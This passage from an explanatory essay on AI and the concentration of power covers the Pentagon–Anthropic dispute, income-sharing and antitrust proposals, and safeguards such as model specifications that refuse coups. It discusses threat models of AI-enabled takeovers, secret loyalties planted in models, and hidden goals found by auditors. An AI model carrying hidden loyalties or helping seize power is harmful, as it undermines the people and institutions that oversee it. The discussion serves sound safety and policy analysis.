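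The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the percentages, because a head of government already commands an army and a police force, which a company leader would have to acquire or neutralise. Still, Cotra (2026) takes the company route seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expecting every country's armed forces to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' forces. A government might then have to restrain a company while relying on that company's product for its own defence.

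### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested what the American government can do to an AI company that limits how the government uses its products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

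Anthropic went to court, but on 25 September a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with a federal court's ruling in California on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three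 major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The case supports nonplus's reason for rating takeovers by companies as less likely. The government objected to Anthropic controlling how the government could use Claude, and within weeks it was removing Anthropic as a supplier. But the procurement law it used let it stop using Claude and did not force Anthropic to drop its limits or hand over a model. So the case does not prove that a state can take command of a company's AI. A government would also find it much harder to drop a company whose AI was far better than anyone else's.

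Anthropic's refusal also did little to restrain the government, which could turn to other suppliers. Competition keeps any one AI company from dominating, but it also makes a company that refuses easier to replace. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding what its army may do, and nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone was planning to seize power. But if a future leader did plan to, limits in suppliers' contracts would be one obstacle, and the ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on them.

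### Why power might stay spread out

Anyone who tried to take over would start far from the goal, and many others would have the motive and the means to stop them. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, so none has had abilities that its rivals couldn't soon match. Governments can regulate a company, seize its data centres or cut off their electricity. Each government also has foreign rivals, some with nuclear weapons, that would resist domination.

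AI can help defenders too. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that AI can discover, and auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud. If courts, legislatures, newspapers and opposition parties had AI systems about as good as the executive's, a leader could not count on outsmarting them.

Powerful people also have selfish reasons to want limits. Few can be confident of ending up in control, so most would do better under rules that stop anyone from taking it. Forethought argues that if a broad consensus forms early enough, powerful actors can keep each other in check. It also doesn't expect full automation to happen overnight, so for some time armies and ministries would still include people who could notice a plot and refuse to take part.

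On nonplus's figures, there is about a 77% chance that control does not end up with fewer than 25 people. But that 77% includes outcomes in which a thousand owners and officials run the world and answer to nobody else. Most of the arguments for dispersal describe a balance among a few companies and governments, which could hold even if everyone else lost the leverage that came from being needed.

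The balance of power among companies could also break down. Cotra thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even with aligned AI, particularly in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A lead of a few months could then be decisive. Some writers argue that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so even a democracy that won the race would become a dictatorship. To seize power this way, the leader would have to act before rivals caught up and before the project's own staff or government intervened. This would be much easier if AI had already replaced the staff.

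## What could keep power spread out, and what has been done?

People could act long before any leader had the chance to seize power. They could give everyone a share of the income from AI, stop a few firms from absorbing the others, or build AI that refuses to help with a takeover. Each measure needs someone to enforce it, and that would often be the government or company whose power it limits.

### Sharing the income

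In the hundred-person economy, the government made up for lost wage taxes by taxing the owners' income at the same rate. Real governments may find that harder, because multinational companies can book their profits in low-tax countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax in *Position*. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies already bill customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without data centres would collect some too.

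The cloud companies that run the models would check the bills. They would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. But some cloud companies also own models, so they would be auditing themselves. People who run open-weight models on their own machines have no cloud company to report them, which Irwin and colleagues list as an open problem. They also discuss the risk that countries with leading AI industries would veto the tax.

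To avoid discouraging investment, the token tax would apply only to final consumption. A household would pay it when using a chatbot, but a manufacturer that replaced its staff with AI would pay nothing on the tokens the AI used, so the tax would miss much of the automation that made it necessary. It also would not restore citizens' leverage, because a government funded by token taxes would need its people no more than one funded by oil. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

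A social wealth fund would instead own part of the economy on everyone's behalf and could pay each person a dividend. Suppose the fund took over a quarter of the large owners' capital in the hundred-person economy, after output had tripled and the labour share had fallen to 10%. It would own a fifth of all capital and could pay everyone $54,000 a year. That would raise the annual income of each of the ninety smaller owners from $90,000 to $144,000 and reduce the large owners' share of income from 73% to 57%.

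Politicians can cut a fund's payments, though. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A fund can also concentrate control, because whoever appoints its managers decides how to vote its shares. Non-voting shares avoid this but leave control with the existing owners. Anthropic, for example, has put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

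Another proposal would help people bargain for income instead of relying on a government to distribute it. AI companies train on the work of journalists, researchers and artists, but copying that work costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the value then goes to whoever can gather and process the work on a large scale. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that producers form organisations to negotiate jointly over payment and permitted uses. This would give them more bargaining power, because an AI company can easily do without one newspaper's archive but might pay a good deal for all of them.

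Regulators may treat joint bargaining as a cartel under competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask them to write explicit exemptions. The producers would also have to stop members from selling separately and AI companies from getting the material indirectly. Even then, they would have leverage only as long as AI companies needed new human work. That need may shrink, given Goldstein and Salib's point about reinforcement learning.

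### Limiting market power

Competition regulators can already block mergers, but since the 1970s and 1980s they have mostly asked whether customers would be worse off. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) proposes that they return to the older aim of limiting concentrated power. Senator John Sherman, the main author of America's first federal antitrust law in 1890, called one man's control over an industry "a kingly prerogative".

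The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in one industry. If firms with 10% and 20% of a market merge, the total rises by 400 points. If a railway monopoly merges with an electricity monopoly, neither industry's total changes. Dai suspected this gap in the law in 2019. Carvalho would also measure how much of the whole economy each person or organisation controls. Someone might buy 51% of a $100 billion company, have it buy 51% of each of ten $10 billion companies, and have each of those buy 51% of ten $1 billion companies. That person would control companies worth $300 billion in total but have a claim on only about $90 billion of that.

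The main argument against intervening is that it would slow innovation. A company has less reason to spend billions on a new model if it expects regulators to break it up for succeeding. Vincent and colleagues quote a 2004 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia warned that heavy antitrust intervention could weaken the incentive to invest. Carvalho agrees that firms need some market power as a reward, but cites research in which a leader too far ahead has less incentive to innovate and can hold back its rivals. On that view, regulators would do the most harm by breaking up firms in a close race and the most good by restraining a firm far ahead of its competitors. In late 2026, the market for AI models looks more like a close race, while the market for chips looks more like one with a leader far ahead.

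If central ownership made firms more productive, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, regulators would have to give up some output to keep power dispersed, and a rival country might not make the same sacrifice. Carvalho expects the biggest obstacle to be the AI industry's spending on lobbying and lawyers. He suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, so that ordinary citizens would help make the laws. These legislators would have less expertise and nobody could vote them out, but Carvalho thinks AI will make human expertise matter less in government.

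He also wants other democracies to build AI systems that they own and control, so that an American company could not paralyse their economies by cutting off access. Denmark, Japan and India have started such projects, but all three depend on Nvidia, so they would reduce reliance on American models more than on American chips.

### Making AI refuse

A coup leader with an AI workforce would still need the AI to obey. Forethought recommends that companies write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and their model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave. The broadest of these rules is that AI should follow the law even when its operator orders otherwise.

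Such a rule would give a robot soldier something like a human soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. It would help least when the law was in dispute, for instance if a president and a parliament each claimed to be the lawful government. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may also be legal, and an autocrat can change the law.

Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Past takeovers needed many people to cooperate, which acted as a check, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to do the same. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. In less clear cases, it should consider whether the method is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person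 is acting openly. Anthropic also wants Claude to support checks and balances even where the law does not require them.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, which addresses the problem of obedient AI more directly than any law passed so far. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining, so the people who control training could remove the refusal. The constitution also covers only general-access models, so specialised models could follow other rules.

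Forethought therefore also proposes safeguards against the companies' own executives. Separate teams would write the specification, produce the training data and train the model, so that planting a secret loyalty in the model would take several conspirators. Staff would review all the code and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal any later tampering. Outside auditors would get access to the model's internals and training data to look for hidden goals. That access seems to help, since in an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams with the training data found a goal the researchers had hidden in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not.

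Forethought recommends that governments ban the use of state AI for partisan ends and limit how many military systems one person can command. Large groups of robots might need orders from several officials, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Armies would buy from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's robots would not affect the other companies' robots. That safeguard fails if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their robots.

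Legislatures and courts would have to enforce most of these limits against the executive, which commands the forces being limited. Contracts could help by letting companies veto certain uses, and Forethought considers them especially promising. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that such contracts can be risky for the company.

### Safeguards in place by late 2026

Anthropic's ownership structure is an unusual attempt to divide control of an AI company. According to Lichtenberg, its seven founders jointly hold, through a separate company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders can never have more than 49.9%. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep this vote when they do. The share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days.

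The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, and the founders elect the rest. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the filing. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

This protects Anthropic from a hostile buyer and from investors who care only about profit, but it does less to protect the public from Anthropic's leaders. If the founders have equal say over their share, four people can direct a majority of the vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Until enough founders leave, the trust is therefore a weaker check than its board seats suggest.

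In June 2026 the American government showed that it could quickly stop an AI company from offering its models. On 2 June a White House executive order invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the Commerce Department's order amounted to a global shutdown because Anthropic could not verify the nationality of so many users.

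The department lifted the controls after a review, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented because the department applied rules on transferring technology to the mere use of a model. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode effectively turned a voluntary framework into licensing.

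This power offers some comfort to anyone worried about an AI company overpowering the state. But Rozenshtein objects that no coherent legal standard governs when the government may use it. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Whatever the reason, a future leader could use the same power against a company that refused to help with something illegal.

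On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee at each company review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audits.

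Forethought recommends outside audits, so the accord is a start. However, the reported terms cover models that misbehave, for example by hacking, but not executives who misuse obedient models. An auditor who reports only to the company's board also cannot warn the public if the board is part of the problem.

### Fewer hands or more?

Some measures that would make AI safer would also put it under the control of fewer people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised this conflict in an August 2026 podcast interview, described in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). He worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He thought that fear of AI escaping human control might bring this about, by persuading people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took the remark as aimed at Amodei,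 who favours more regulation. Regulation would constrain Altman's company, and its most powerful models are closed, but his worry is still reasonable.

The case for restricting AI to fewer people is strongest where one person could use it to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. If each person with access independently has a 1% chance of misusing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. Licensing would let a government stop a release before that many people had access. Limits on open weights would matter even more, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train away its refusals. Forethought accepts that a single national project could also end the race between domestic labs, spend more on safety and better protect its models from foreign theft.

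But the calculation counts only misuse that others cannot stop. Someone who uses AI to seize a government is easier to stop if other people have AI of similar quality, so having more holders of advanced AI can reduce that danger. A single project would remove those rivals, and any AI it lent to outside auditors might share the secret loyalty they were looking for. Every ministry and army unit would depend on one supplier, and no competitor would push that supplier to share its best systems.

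Licensing keeps several companies in business, but an official who can refuse a licence can reward friends and punish critics. If the requirements are expensive to meet, they also favour the largest firms. A law could limit both dangers by requiring officials to publish the standards in advance and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The June order on Anthropic's models came without a general standard or a public explanation of why other companies' models were exempt.

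Limits on open weights would remove an alternative that no company or government can switch off, though it is less certain how much that alternative spreads power. Vincent and colleagues point out that open models do little to decentralise power if closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. Both conditions held to some degree in late 2026.

Forethought's compromise is to decide who gets access separately for each AI ability, so that no single actor has any ability to itself. Companies would widely share AI that is good at strategy, including with opposition parties if it were too disruptive to release to the public. They would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Few people would have access to weapons research, but several branches of government would oversee it.

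Forethought would avoid a single national project to build AGI unless other risks made it necessary. If a country built one anyway, Forethought would want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it, and several private companies to adapt and sell its models. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a partial precedent for allied oversight, since it set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

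These protections would be hardest to keep when they were most needed. *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards they found inconvenient, and that badly executed efforts to spread power could backfire. A merger of the leading labs would be especially hard to reverse, because restoring competition would mean taking staff, chips and models away from the people running the most capable AI in the country.
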